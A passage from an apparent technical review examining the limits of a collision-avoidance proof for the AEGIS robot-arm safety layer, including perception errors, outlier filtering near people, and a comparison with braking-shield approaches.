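The arm still collided with something in 31% of runs, even though Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle. Their proof assumes that AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and that each ellipsoid encloses its object. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system chose the wrong object, misjudged its position, or underestimated its size. The proof also covers only the gripper, so another part of the arm could hit something.

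The probability of a collision between the gripper and an obstacle therefore has two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \Pr(\text{scene wrong}) + \Pr(\text{collision} \mid \text{scene right}).$$

The proof shows that the second part is zero but does not cover the first. If AEGIS identifies a milk carton as the main obstacle and someone's hand is also on the table, the layer will keep the gripper away from the carton but may let it hit the hand. *h* would stay positive throughout, because it measures only the distance to the carton.

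AEGIS removes stray points from its measurements by discarding the 20% furthest from the obstacle's centre, which could also cause problems near people. If a person reaches across the table, their outstretched hand could be among the discarded points. Hu and colleagues used objects as obstacles, not people, and leave fast-moving obstacles to future work. They also tried AEGIS on a physical arm, but present the results as a video without collision rates.

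Putting a braking shield like Thumm and Althoff's around the large model seems a safer way to protect people. The shield doesn't have to interpret the instruction, and it works the same way whether the model has 483 parameters or 7 billion. But it still has to locate the person's whole body, and the camera-based version by Thumm, Frei and colleagues quantifies the location error only for people whose movements resemble those in the recordings.
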